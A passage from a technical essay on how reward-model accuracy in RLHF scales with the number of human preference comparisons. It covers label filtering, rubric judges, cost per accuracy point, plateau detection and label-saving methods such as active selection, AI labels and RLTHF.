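The team also trained two reward models on the company's own preference data, one of which had gone through the forum stage, and used each to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The policy trained with the forum-based reward model scored 1 to 8 points higher on all five internal tests. The paper reports one policy of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

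### Are the rejected pairs noise?

The Skywork and WorldPM researchers both examined pairs that a reward model would filter out, but interpreted them differently. The Skywork researchers, Liu, Zeng and colleagues, treat these pairs as wrongly labelled. In their experiments, reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back raised the average benchmark score by 4 points after round 8. In the final version, adding reversed pairs from the 14 million rejected ones raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

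Wang, Lin and colleagues used an existing reward model to filter forum pairs. Filtering raised the RewardBench score of a model trained on Quora pairs from 69.0 to 85.4, but added only half a point for StackExchange. They also trained a model on StackExchange pairs that the filter had rejected. It scored about 20%, far below chance, so reversing its choices would have given about 80%. They conclude that rejected pairs reflect real but different human preferences, and that filtering teaches a model to copy the filter.

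The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but the 20% score isn't good evidence for the first half, because random labels would give the same result. If all the original labels were coin flips, the filter would still reject exactly the pairs whose label contradicted its own choice, and a model trained on those pairs would learn the opposite of the filter's preferences.

This problem also affects Skywork's filtering, since adding reversed pairs partly trains the model on the filter's opinions. But when the Skywork researchers had people check a sample, the checkers agreed with the existing label on 86% of the pairs that the process kept and with the reversed label on 92% of those it reversed. Using two older reward models as the filter gave only 71% and 60%. Reversing labels therefore made sense for that pool, in which over 99% of pairs had prompts or responses written by language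 models. A developer whose annotators disagree about values or taste would risk removing the minority view by reversing labels.

### CDRRM: a judge that stops improving at 3,000 samples

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much earlier plateau. Its system has two parts, each built on a language model with 8 billion parameters. One writes a rubric, a short list of criteria for judging two particular responses, and the other uses the rubric to decide which response is better. For a request to summarise a company's website, for example, one criterion was that the summary must not break off mid-sentence. A judge without the rubric had preferred a long response that broke off this way.

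The judge improved markedly as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 samples, then stayed flat up to 20,000. The rubric writer levelled off sooner. An untrained judge using its rubrics had an average benchmark score of 85.6 when the writer was trained on 1,000 samples and 86.0 when it was trained on 12,000.

Each of these samples includes a justification of several sentences, which gives a model far more to learn from than the single bit in a human comparison. The pairs came from a mixture of public datasets, some with AI labels. A language model with 235 billion parameters then wrote the rubrics and a justification for each verdict, and the researchers discarded rubrics that led it to the wrong choice. The training taught a small model to imitate the larger one's written reasoning.

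The judge also had little left to learn. Without any training, it scored 76.4 on its own and 85.8 with the rubrics. Training on 3,000 samples raised the score with rubrics to 87.0. An ordinary reward model has to learn what annotators value from thousands of their choices. If it gained one point per doubling, going from 3,000 to 20,000 comparisons would add 2.7 points. The CDRRM plateau isn't evidence against such a gain, because the judge may have reached a limit set by its teacher or its own size, which more samples of the same kind can't remove.

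### Benchmark scores and held-out labels

Most of the scores for these public datasets come from benchmarks, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta measured accuracy on held-out labels from their own annotators. Benchmark scores and held-out accuracy can move in opposite directions, as the Skywork comparison of public datasets illustrates. The comparison included two collections of Chatbot Arena votes, with about 55,000 and 100,000 pairs, and one of its seven benchmarks also consists of Chatbot Arena votes.

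| Training data | Accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 Chatbot Arena pairs | 67.1% | 62.5 |
| 100,000 Chatbot Arena pairs | 69.4% | 61.7 |
| All public datasets combined | 65.5% | 68.9 |

The reward model trained on the larger collection was 2.3 points better at predicting votes from the same site than the one trained on the smaller collection. That is a gain of about 2.7 points per doubling, though this rate is uncertain because the collections may differ in more than size. The larger collection also gave better predictions of those votes than any other dataset in the comparison, or all of them combined. Its benchmark average was lower than the smaller collection's, so a developer who looked only at that average would conclude that the extra votes had not helped.

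Many benchmark questions have a correct answer or a deliberately planted flaw, so a reward model can score higher by getting better at mathematics or at spotting errors, without learning anything about what a particular group of users prefers. This is probably why careful checking helped so much in the Skywork experiments and why forum data helped most on objective tests. Improvement on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee improvement on others. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 brought no consistent gain on other benchmarks.

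The researchers' own 1.7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on the benchmarks, 75.2 to 70.4, but agreed less often with human judgements from their private test set, 71.0% to 74.3%. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on both, with 81.2% agreement, and policies trained with it also did better than policies trained with earlier reward models. A benchmark gain of a few points may therefore not mean better agreement with human judgements, though a large enough gain does seem to.

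The case for quality over quantity is strongest when a developer draws on a mixed public pool with many wrong labels, where human filtering raised scores far more than millions of raw pairs did. It's weaker for a company that already collects consistent comparisons from its own annotators, because such a company has fewer wrong labels to remove. The flat curves in the public experiments are compatible with the log-linear ones that OpenAI and Anthropic measured, since a reward model can keep getting better at predicting one group of annotators without scoring higher on other people's tests. Before buying more comparisons, a developer needs a test set labelled by the people whose preferences the reward model should predict.

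## Where the gains shrink and what an accuracy point costs

In OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by between one and two points. The table compares these results with the other cases, and a cell is empty where a paper gives no number. The first six rows use test labels from the same project as the training labels. The last three use benchmarks or other people's labels, so their scores are on a different scale.

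| Case | Comparisons | Parameters | Gain per doubling | Final accuracy | Annotator agreement | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 8,000 to 64,000 | 160 million to 13 billion | 1.1 | | 72% | no |
| Web-researched answers, 2021 | 2,000 to 16,000 | 760 million to 175 billion | 1.8 | | 73% | no |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 99,000 to 1.19 million, depending on the count | 6 billion | | 72.4% | 72.6% | |
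| Anthropic, helpfulness, 2022 | up to about 90,000 | 13 million to 52 billion | about 1.0 | 71.5% at 80,000, by formula | | no |
| Llama 2, helpfulness, 2023 | 5,561 to 1.4 million | up to 70 billion | at most 1.7 | 63.2% | | no |
| Small model on Anthropic's data, 2026 | 17,000 to 85,000 | 125 million | about 3, up to 68,000 | 62.2% | | dip at the last step |
| Unfiltered public pairs, 2025 | 80,000 to 13 million | 8 billion | 0.6, up to 1 million | | | yes |
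| Forum pairs, subjective tests, 2025 | up to 15 million | 1.5 to 72 billion | | | | yes |
| Judge with written rubrics, 2026 | 1,000 to 20,000 | 8 billion | | 87.0 | | yes, from 3,000 |

Anthropic's agreement cell is empty because the 63% it published measures how often annotators agreed with researchers. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure as agreement between annotators, but annotators may well have agreed with each other more often than that.

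Among the first, second and fourth rows, the gain per doubling is smaller where the dataset is larger. These rows differ in task, test set and starting model, so they may not be parts of one flattening curve.

The gain from each additional comparison shrinks much faster than the gain from each doubling. Another 1,000 comparisons would raise accuracy by 0.16 points on the web-researched answers at 16,000 comparisons, 0.025 points on the Reddit summaries at 64,000, and 0.019 points on Anthropic's data at 80,000. At 1.4 million comparisons, if each doubling added one point, another 1,000 would add 0.001 points.

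### How many comparisons buy one point

On a log-linear curve, going from n comparisons to a larger number n′ adds b·log2(n′/n) points. Setting this equal to 1 gives n′ = n·2^(1/b), so the next point takes

n(2^(1/b) − 1)

more comparisons.

| Gain per doubling (b) | Extra comparisons for the next point, as a multiple of n |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.88 |
| 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 3.0 | 0.26 |

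For the Reddit summaries, accuracy rises 1.1 points per doubling, so at 64,000 comparisons the next point takes about 56,000 more. For the web-researched answers, it rises 1.8 points per doubling, so at 16,000 comparisons the next point takes about 7,500 more. By Anthropic's formula, the next point at 80,000 comparisons takes about 76,000 more if the logarithm is natural, or 291,000 more if it is base 10.

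At Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons, gaining one more point of accuracy would take another 0.67 million or 1.25 million, depending on which of OpenAI's two rates is used. Nobody has shown that either rate holds with that many comparisons.

The result is sensitive to b. If the true rate on Reddit summaries were 0.9 points per doubling instead of 1.1, the next point would take 74,000 comparisons, and at 1.3 it would take 45,000. Each later point takes 2^(1/b) times as many comparisons as the one before. At a rate of 1.1, the second extra point takes about 106,000 comparisons and the third 198,000, so three points require 360,000 in total.

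### Labour and prices

Nakano and colleagues report that comparing two web-researched answers took about ten minutes on average. Their 16,000 training comparisons therefore took about 2,700 hours, and the 7,500 more needed to gain another point of accuracy would take a further 1,250 hours. They hired 56 contractors, most of whom had a university degree, and the five busiest supplied about half the data.

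Stiennon and colleagues say only that their training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 2,000 to 10,000 hours, each of the 64,832 comparisons took two to nine minutes on average, including the time annotators spent writing down how they understood each summary. Another 56,000 comparisons would take about 1,700 to 8,700 hours.

Both projects paid by the hour, but their papers don't state the rate, so the price has to come from other papers. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid people on the crowdwork site Prolific £9 an hour to label TikTok comments for hate speech. The platform's fee added a third, bringing the cost to about $16 an hour. Each comment took about 19 seconds and cost 8 cents, but comparing two long answers is much more work, so the hourly cost is more useful. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports paying $18 an hour on Amazon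 Mechanical Turk. That project spent $1,000 on 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single responses. If comparing two responses takes twice as long as rating one, each comparison cost $0.25.

Other papers give a price per label, reached in quite different ways:

- Liu and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.70 per pair for the human labels behind Skywork-Reward-V2. Each took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so the full cost of the labour was higher.
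- *HRLAIF* (2024), a Chinese project, puts the cost at ¥6.3 per pair with three annotators on each, which is ¥2.1 or about $0.30 per judgement.
- Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, arrive at $0.67 by multiplying Google Cloud's list price for text classification, about $0.11 per 50 words, by an average of 304 words. This leaves out the cost of training annotators.
- Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, repeat a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per example.
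- Banerjee and colleagues use $1.30. They start from an Anthropic red-teaming project of 2022, which reported spending at least $60,000 on crowdworkers, and divide by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Each sample was a whole conversation, so a single choice between two responses probably cost less.

Estimates for Llama 2 are much higher. Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* extrapolates from known contracts to estimate that Meta's 1.4 million comparisons cost $6 million to $10 million, or $4.20 to $7.10 each. The newsletter's earlier range of $8 million to $25 million implies up to $17.60 each. A later Interconnects article infers from Llama 2's numbers and rumours that Meta likely spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data. All three estimates come from the same newsletter, so they aren't independent.

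Length explains only part of the difference. The average Llama 2 comparison had about 1,030 tokens of dialogue and responses, or roughly 775 words. At Google's price per word, a comparison of that length would cost $1.70 and the whole dataset $2.4 million, less than half the lowest estimate. The rest of the difference may come from vendors' charges for recruiting, training and managing annotators, which list prices and crowdworkers' wages mostly leave out.

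Specialists cost even more. At an assumed $100 an hour, a ten-minute comparison costs $17. Liu and colleagues found pairs that only an expert in the subject could judge, and used language models with search tools because they weren't paying for experts.

### From prices to a cost per point

The next table matches each dataset with the prices that fit it best.

| Starting point | Extra comparisons | Low cost of a point | High cost of a point | Basis |
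|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-researched answers, 16,000 | 7,500 | $20,000 | $125,000 | ten minutes each, at $16 or an assumed $100 an hour |
| Reddit summaries, 64,000 | 56,000 | $28,000 | $156,000 | 1,700 hours at $16 or 8,700 hours at $18 |
| Anthropic, helpfulness, 80,000 | 76,000 or 291,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 | $1.30 to $1.55 each |
| Llama 2, 1.4 million | 0.67 or 1.25 million | $2.8 million | $22 million | $4.20 to $17.60 each |

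Much of the spread between rows comes from the size of the dataset, but the price per comparison also matters a great deal. A developer who has 64,000 comparisons and gains 1.1 points per doubling would pay $5,600 for the next point at the lowest price above ($0.10) and about $1 million at the highest ($17.60).

A developer who has already collected some comparisons can estimate the cost of the next accuracy point from its own spending instead of these outside prices. If the price per comparison stays the same, the next point costs the total spent so far multiplied by 2^(1/b) − 1, where b is the number of points gained each time the dataset doubles. At 1.1 points per doubling, a developer who has spent $100,000 will pay about $88,000 for the next point.

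Actual spending is likely to be higher, because some purchased comparisons aren't used to train the final reward model. Lambert describes a small vendor contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with a larger share of the early batches discarded for poor quality. At $4.20 to $7.10 each, $500,000 buys 70,000 to 120,000 comparisons. If the developer discards a third of them, the price of each usable comparison rises by half.

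Large developers may spend more on human data as a whole than on computation. ddkang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of the computation used to train that year's top models. But the labelling figure is the total revenue of several data companies, which do many kinds of work besides comparisons, and the computing figure covers only selected models.

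A point of accuracy can look expensive because it's a small unit. Banerjee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy directly on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, without a separate reward model. Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 12,000 raised the policy's win rate against reference summaries, as judged by an AI, from 31% to 53%. At $1.30 per comparison, that is about $530 per point of win rate. Over the same range, a reward model that gains 1.1 points of accuracy per doubling would gain only 2.2 points. Part of the policy's improvement was recovery, though, because the model had scored 41% before this training and the first few hundred comparisons had made it worse.

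### Telling a plateau from a slow rise

To show that accuracy has stopped rising, a researcher has to rule out a gain that may be small. If the true gain is exactly two standard errors, a researcher who requires two standard errors before reporting a gain will miss it half the time. Missing it only one time in five takes a gain of 2.8 standard errors. When two reward models face the same N test comparisons and pick different winners on a fraction d of them, detecting a gain of g at that level requires

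N = d(2.8/g)²

With d at 10%, accuracy near 70% and a true gain of one point per doubling, the required test sets are as follows.

| Extra training data | True gain | Same test set for both models | Separate test set for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 doublings, as in Llama 2's last week | 0.28 points | 100,000 | 420,000 |
| 1 doubling | 1 point | 7,800 | 33,000 |
| 2 doublings | 2 points | 2,000 | 8,200 |
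| 3 doublings | 3 points | 900 | 3,700 |

Doubling the training data more times is therefore a much better way to detect a slow rise in accuracy than adding test comparisons. Reward models trained on very different amounts of data will disagree on more than 10% of the pairs, so the estimates in the lower rows are somewhat optimistic.

A larger test set doesn't reduce chance differences between training runs. Suppose accuracy varies across runs on the same amount of data with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so chance could easily hide a one-point gain. Researchers would need four runs at each amount of training data to detect that gain reliably, even with an unlimited test set.

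The test set also has to stay fixed, and the smaller training sets should be random samples of the largest one.

The benchmark scores from Skywork's filtering experiment show that a short flat stretch can be mistaken for a plateau. With human guidance, the average score rose slowly from 74.0 after round 1 to 75.0 after round 4, then jumped to 76.8. It barely moved over the next two rounds, reaching 77.2, and then jumped to 79.0. Liu and colleagues describe the version without human guidance as levelling off at about 74 to 75, but one small drop at the end is not enough to establish a plateau. That version's score had risen from 72.2 after round 4 to 74.8 after round 7, despite a dip of 0.4 points in round 6, before it fell by 0.6 points in round 8.

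They suggest that a developer can reasonably stop buying data when another million filtered pairs add less than, for example, 0.3 points. This rule doesn't require a plateau either. A log-linear curve that gains one point per doubling never flattens, but its gains fall to that level at about 4.3 million pairs. The rule is still sensible as a limit on spending. At $0.01 per automatically filtered pair, the price in their budgeting example, a gain of 0.3 points per million pairs costs about $33,000 a point. At their price of $0.50 for a human label, it would cost about $1.7 million a point.

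None of the experiments on held-out human labels meets all the conditions for establishing a plateau. Only the small model on Anthropic's data showed any sign of one, a small dip over the last third of a doubling. WebGPT's 5,500 evaluation comparisons were enough to detect its average gain of 1.8 points over a single doubling, so a plateau at 16,000 training comparisons would probably have been visible. Anthropic's helpfulness test set had about 4,800 comparisons, so a one-point gain is only a little over two standard errors. Llama 2 has by far the most doublings, but its later comparisons differed from its earlier ones.

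The three plateaus in the first table are longer. Accuracy stayed flat for 2.7 doublings of the data for the judge with written rubrics, and for more than three with the unfiltered public pairs. Adding forum pairs stopped improving accuracy on the subjective tests early in a run of 15 million pairs. These plateaus are convincing for the settings tested, but none came from training and testing on comparisons from the same group. The forum-trained models kept improving on held-out forum votes.

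### Why a curve flattens

The accuracy curve can flatten because annotators disagree, the reward model is too small, new comparisons repeat information from earlier ones, or the pairs get harder. In all four cases, more of the same comparisons add little accuracy for the money, but the remedies differ.

Disagreement among annotators sets a ceiling on accuracy, and gains shrink sooner when the ceiling is closer. The table shows the gains for a reward model with 70% accuracy under two ceilings consistent with 72% or 73% agreement. It assumes that the next doubling of comparisons adds 1.1 points and that each doubling closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling.

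| Doubling | Log-linear | Ceiling at 83% | Ceiling at 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2nd | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3rd | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4th | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5th | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 |

With the high ceiling, five doublings add 0.9 points less than a log-linear curve would, which would be hard to notice. With the low ceiling, the slowdown would be obvious by the third doubling.

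Better labelling can also raise the ceiling. On the hardest pairs, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another only about 65% of the time, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons together. Some of that increase may be deference, but it suggests that much of the disagreement came from oversights and unclear criteria rather than fixed differences in taste. At Skywork, people working without language models matched the project's verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, so they got about a fifth wrong even where the answer was fairly clear. Better instructions and tools would reduce such errors, whereas more labels of the same quality would only average them out.

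Two annotators may agree far more often on one task than on another. In a check by Banerjee and colleagues, two of the researchers agreed on 80% of helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of summary comparisons. Under the ceiling formula, a reward model could then reach at most 89% accuracy on helpfulness and 72% on summaries. With 50 comparisons per task, the agreement rates are uncertain by 11 to 14 points either way, so they support little beyond measuring agreement separately for each task.

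A reward model that is too small levels off while a larger one trained on the same data keeps improving. This happened with the forum pairs, where some objective tests improved only for the largest model. It may also explain the dip in the 125-million-parameter model's accuracy. Training a larger model to check for this costs much less than buying more labels. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour on a graphics processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. At that speed, training a reward model of that size on 64,000 comparisons would cost tens of dollars, while the labels needed to gain another point of accuracy would cost tens of thousands.

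A larger reward model costs more to use because it scores every response while the policy trains. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter summary policy took about 320 GPU-days, or about $13,000 at the same rental price. Hardware has changed since 2020, so this is only a rough guide. Still, doubling the reward model's size on that task added 1.8 points, and the extra computation would probably have cost less than the comparisons needed to gain one point. Doubling the size added 0.4 points on the web-researched answers, so buying comparisons looks relatively better there.

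Redundant data are harder to detect because they increase the number of comparisons without adding much information. More than half of the Reddit posts in the summary dataset came from one forum, r/relationships, and about two thirds concerned relationships. Another thousand comparisons from such posts may improve a reward model less than a thousand on other subjects. Repeating prompts has a similar effect. If comparisons from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, going from four per prompt to eight increases the effective number of comparisons by only 0.6 doublings, so a true gain of 1.1 points per doubling would be measured as 0.7 points.

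Banerjee and colleagues suspect that their synthetic comparisons were redundant, since they all came from one small language model and one AI judge. Policies trained on them improved little, or got worse, beyond the first few hundred dollars' worth, or about 20,000 to 40,000 pairs for helpfulness. Human comparisons of one policy's responses could also be redundant, though the human data in that study kept helping at the largest budget on most tasks.

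Harder pairs are the best-documented cause of low accuracy in large human datasets, and they became more common in both Anthropic's and Meta's later batches. They also make each added point of accuracy more expensive, because each comparison takes longer and improves the model less. Llama 2's average example nearly doubled in length over the 14 weeks, so at a fixed price per word a comparison would have cost almost twice as much by the end. Developers may still need these comparisons most, since they resemble the current policy's outputs.

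Limited model size and harder pairs have the most direct evidence of the four causes. No experiment has shown a reward model stuck at its agreement ceiling. A developer whose curve seems to have flattened can test for all four before paying for another doubling. Training a larger model on the same data tests for limited capacity. Training on equal numbers of old and new comparisons, with the same test set, shows whether the new ones improve accuracy less. Training on the same number of comparisons spread over more prompts shows whether the existing comparisons are redundant. Having a second person label 1,000 test pairs measures agreement to within about 3 points and costs about $1,300 at Banerjee's price.

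## Getting the same accuracy from fewer human comparisons

A developer who can't afford another doubling of the data can train the reward model on cheap preference data first, have people label only the most informative pairs, or have language models do part of the labelling. The gains from these methods are easier to judge when converted into human comparisons. If accuracy rises by b points per doubling, a method that adds g points to a reward model trained on n comparisons is worth

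n(2^(g/b) − 1)

more comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons and one point per doubling, a gain of two points replaces another 30,000.

### Forum votes before human comparisons

In 2021 Anthropic tested preference model pretraining, a training stage that comes before the reward model trains on comparisons from paid annotators. In this stage, the model trains on a large number of pairs whose preference labels come from public website data. On StackExchange and Reddit, users' votes rank the replies to a post, and the higher-ranked reply in a pair counts as preferred. On Wikipedia, when editors undo a change, the version they restore counts as preferred to the one they removed. Anthropic also used this stage to train its 2022 reward models.

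A new reward model must first learn that its output should reflect quality at all. It can learn this from votes, along with standards that most readers share, such as correctness and relevance. The paid comparisons are then needed only for what is particular to the task and the annotators. In the 2021 experiments, models trained to rank responses also did much better than models trained to imitate good ones, which is a reason to use the votes as comparisons instead of training only on the most popular answers.

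Training WorldPM's largest model on forum data before training it on 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs raised its accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes by 1.9 points. If each doubling of the number of comparisons adds 1.0 to 1.8 points, matching that gain without the forum data would take about 7,500 to 19,000 more comparisons.

At $0.50 each, those comparisons would cost $4,000 to $10,000. The forum stage trains a 72-billion-parameter model on 15 million pairs, which takes about 6.5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations if a pair averages 1,000 tokens. A graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 4,500 hours, which would cost about $8,000 at $1.75 an hour. Buying more comparisons could therefore be just as cheap for a single small project. The forum stage is worth its cost when a developer reuses the resulting model for many reward models, or when each comparison needs an expert.

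Forum voters are also not the people whose preferences the reward model should predict, so the model may learn patterns from their votes that don't match those preferences. Training on the human comparisons comes last and can correct some of these patterns. A developer can check whether the forum stage helps by training two reward models on the same human comparisons, one with the forum stage and one without, and testing both on labels from its own annotators.

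### An informative pair and an uninformative one

Active selection means generating many candidate pairs and having people label only those likely to be most informative for the reward model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use the reward model's uncertainty about a pair to estimate how informative it is. They attach 100 small networks to the reward model, each starting from different random weights, so their predictions differ most where the data constrain them least. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs, and people label the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most.

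One of the prompts was to classify the sentiment of a comment about the water in vegetables as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", because choosing between them shows which reading the annotator considers right.

A pair can be uninformative even when the prediction is close to 50%. For the two positive answers, all the networks might predict 50% because the answers are equally good. For the other pair, five networks might predict 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Both sets of predictions average 50%, but a label can show that some of the networks are wrong only for the second pair, where they disagree.

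Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, instead use Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's weights. Suppose two responses differ by x in some feature, and the reward model gives one of them a probability p of winning. A label then adds

x² · p(1 − p)

to the information about that feature's weight. The second factor is largest when the outcome is open. Shen, Sun and Ton compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. But the first factor favours responses that differ a lot, and such pairs tend to have a predictable winner. If the feature's weight is 1 and nothing else differs, x is simply the score gap, and the two factors combine as follows.

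| Score gap | Chance that the better response wins | Information from one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

In this simple case, the best pair has a likely but uncertain winner. With many features, the developer also has to avoid choosing pairs that all test the same feature. Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight selection rules, using gold reward models in place of annotators. The two rules that chose a whole batch for its combined Fisher information produced the reward models that ranked responses best, and their results were the most stable. Choosing only the pairs closest to 50%, or only those with the largest predicted gaps, did worse.

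### Near-ties or clear differences

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labelling near-ties. Suppose the reward model estimates the score gap in one pair at 3, give or take 2, and in another at 0.2, give or take 0.8. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range (1 to 5) is above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second range (−0.6 to 1) includes zero, so either response could still be the winner. Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and picks the pair with the largest result. Here the results are −1 and 0.6, so it picks the second pair.

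In theory, their rule can need far fewer labels than a standard method that reduces uncertainty everywhere. In their example, d unrelated pairs each need their own labels. One pair has a small gap ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. The standard method needs about d/ε² labels, while their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

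Their goal, though, is to get the winner right in every pair, however close. When the gap is 0.1, annotators split 52.5 to 47.5, so learning the right winner raises a reward model's agreement with them on such pairs from 47.5% to 52.5%. A developer who cares about average accuracy might do better to use those labels on other pairs.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got their best results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* from pairs of answers that clearly differed in quality. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, chose one pair of answers per prompt by various rules, and had another language model judge each pair. The table shows points gained over the starting model, averaged across four benchmarks for policies and measured on RewardBench 2 for reward models.

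| Pair chosen for each prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that are probably among the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The researchers treat differences of less than 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair didn't clearly improve the reward model, and it produced a worse policy than choosing pairs at random. Pairs with large differences worked well partly because the judge is less likely to mislabel them. The 30 models also provided responses of widely varying quality to choose from, whereas responses from a single policy are more alike.

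### Label savings, mostly from simulators

Asghari and colleagues report the largest saving. Their policy, trained with a new method on fewer than 20,000 selected choices, did as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. The saving therefore reflects both the selection and the new training method. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator drew each choice at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula and also evaluated the finished policies.

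Much of this saving comes from comparing the policy's latest responses as it trains. The ordinary method compared only the original policy's responses, while the new one updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 choices. A version that made the same updates but picked pairs at random also beat the ordinary method by a wide margin. The researchers project that a million selected choices would match a billion ordinary ones, but they measured the ordinary method only up to about 200,000 choices, so the projection extends its curve 5,000-fold.

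Melikidze and colleagues found a much smaller saving for reward models than for policies. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs beat those trained on 60,000 random ones, saving at least 50,000 AI-labelled pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without selection, saving about 20,000. If accuracy rises one point each time the number of pairs doubles, a reward model trained on 60,000 pairs would be only 0.6 points more accurate than one trained on 40,000.

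Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), however, found no saving in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, using AI labels on the policies' own responses. They selected prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large predicted difference. These policies won no more often than those trained on random pairs, and each round took 20 times as long. They suggest that random choice works well because fresh responses from a capable policy are already varied enough. Selection did protect one small model, Gemma-2B, from collapses in its general abilities during training.

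The extra computing time would matter little if it saved enough human labels, since a ten-minute comparison costs far more than scoring a few hundred candidate pairs. But none of these language-model studies had people label the selected pairs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) did use crowdworkers' labels for simulated control tasks, and no selection method beat random choice. All the reward models predicted those labels poorly, so the test had little chance of revealing a difference.

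Frequent retraining is also harder with human annotators. Shen, Sun and Ton got better results from smaller batches, down to 125 labels. According to Lambert, data vendors plan their annotators' work weeks or months ahead. Meta's smallest weekly batch for Llama 2 had 5,561 comparisons, enough for 44 rounds of 125. A developer who can update the selection only once a week will probably save fewer comparisons than in the simulations.

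### AI labels at about a cent each

Many teams new to RLHF use AI labels instead of human comparisons because collecting human data is so much work. Lambert adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows what mixture of human and AI labels the latest models are trained on.

Liu and colleagues budget $0.01 for an automatically filtered pair, against $0.50 for a human label. A rough calculation supports the $0.01 figure. An average Llama 2 comparison has about 1,030 tokens, so processing it with a language model costs about half a cent at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. Judging it twice, once with the responses in each order, costs about a cent.

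AI labels can replace more human comparisons when they match human choices more often. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with annotators 58.6% of the time in 2023, while Meta's final reward model reached 63.2%. If that reward model gained one point each time the number of comparisons doubled, it would have passed 58.6% at about 58,000 comparisons and needed nearly 1.4 million more to gain the remaining 4.6 points. GPT-4's labels could therefore have replaced tens of thousands of early comparisons but not the later ones. Current models would probably replace more.

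The value of AI labels also depends on whether their errors are random. Suppose AI labels match human preferences on 75% of pairs. If the errors are random, then by the 1/(2p−1)² rule, four AI labels are worth one error-free label and cost four cents. If the AI instead makes the same mistake on every pair of a certain kind, the reward model learns the mistake, and its accuracy stays near 75% however many labels the developer adds.

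### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to correct AI mistakes. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on these labels. The researchers then sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's choice. They keep GPT-4o's label where the model strongly agrees and reverse it where the model strongly disagrees. People label some of the pairs in between, starting with those closest to the reversed ones. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The process runs for several rounds.

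With human labels on 6% of Anthropic's comparisons, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels on 7% of the Reddit summary comparisons, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs added only about 1 and 2 points, respectively. The researchers also trained policies on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare those policies with the starting model.

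| Labels | Win rate on Anthropic's data | Win rate on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with doubtful pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

For a dataset of 100,000 pairs, this method would need 6,000 to 7,000 human labels instead of 100,000. At $0.50 per human label and $0.01 per AI label, the total cost would be about $4,000 to $4,500, compared with $50,000 for human labels alone.

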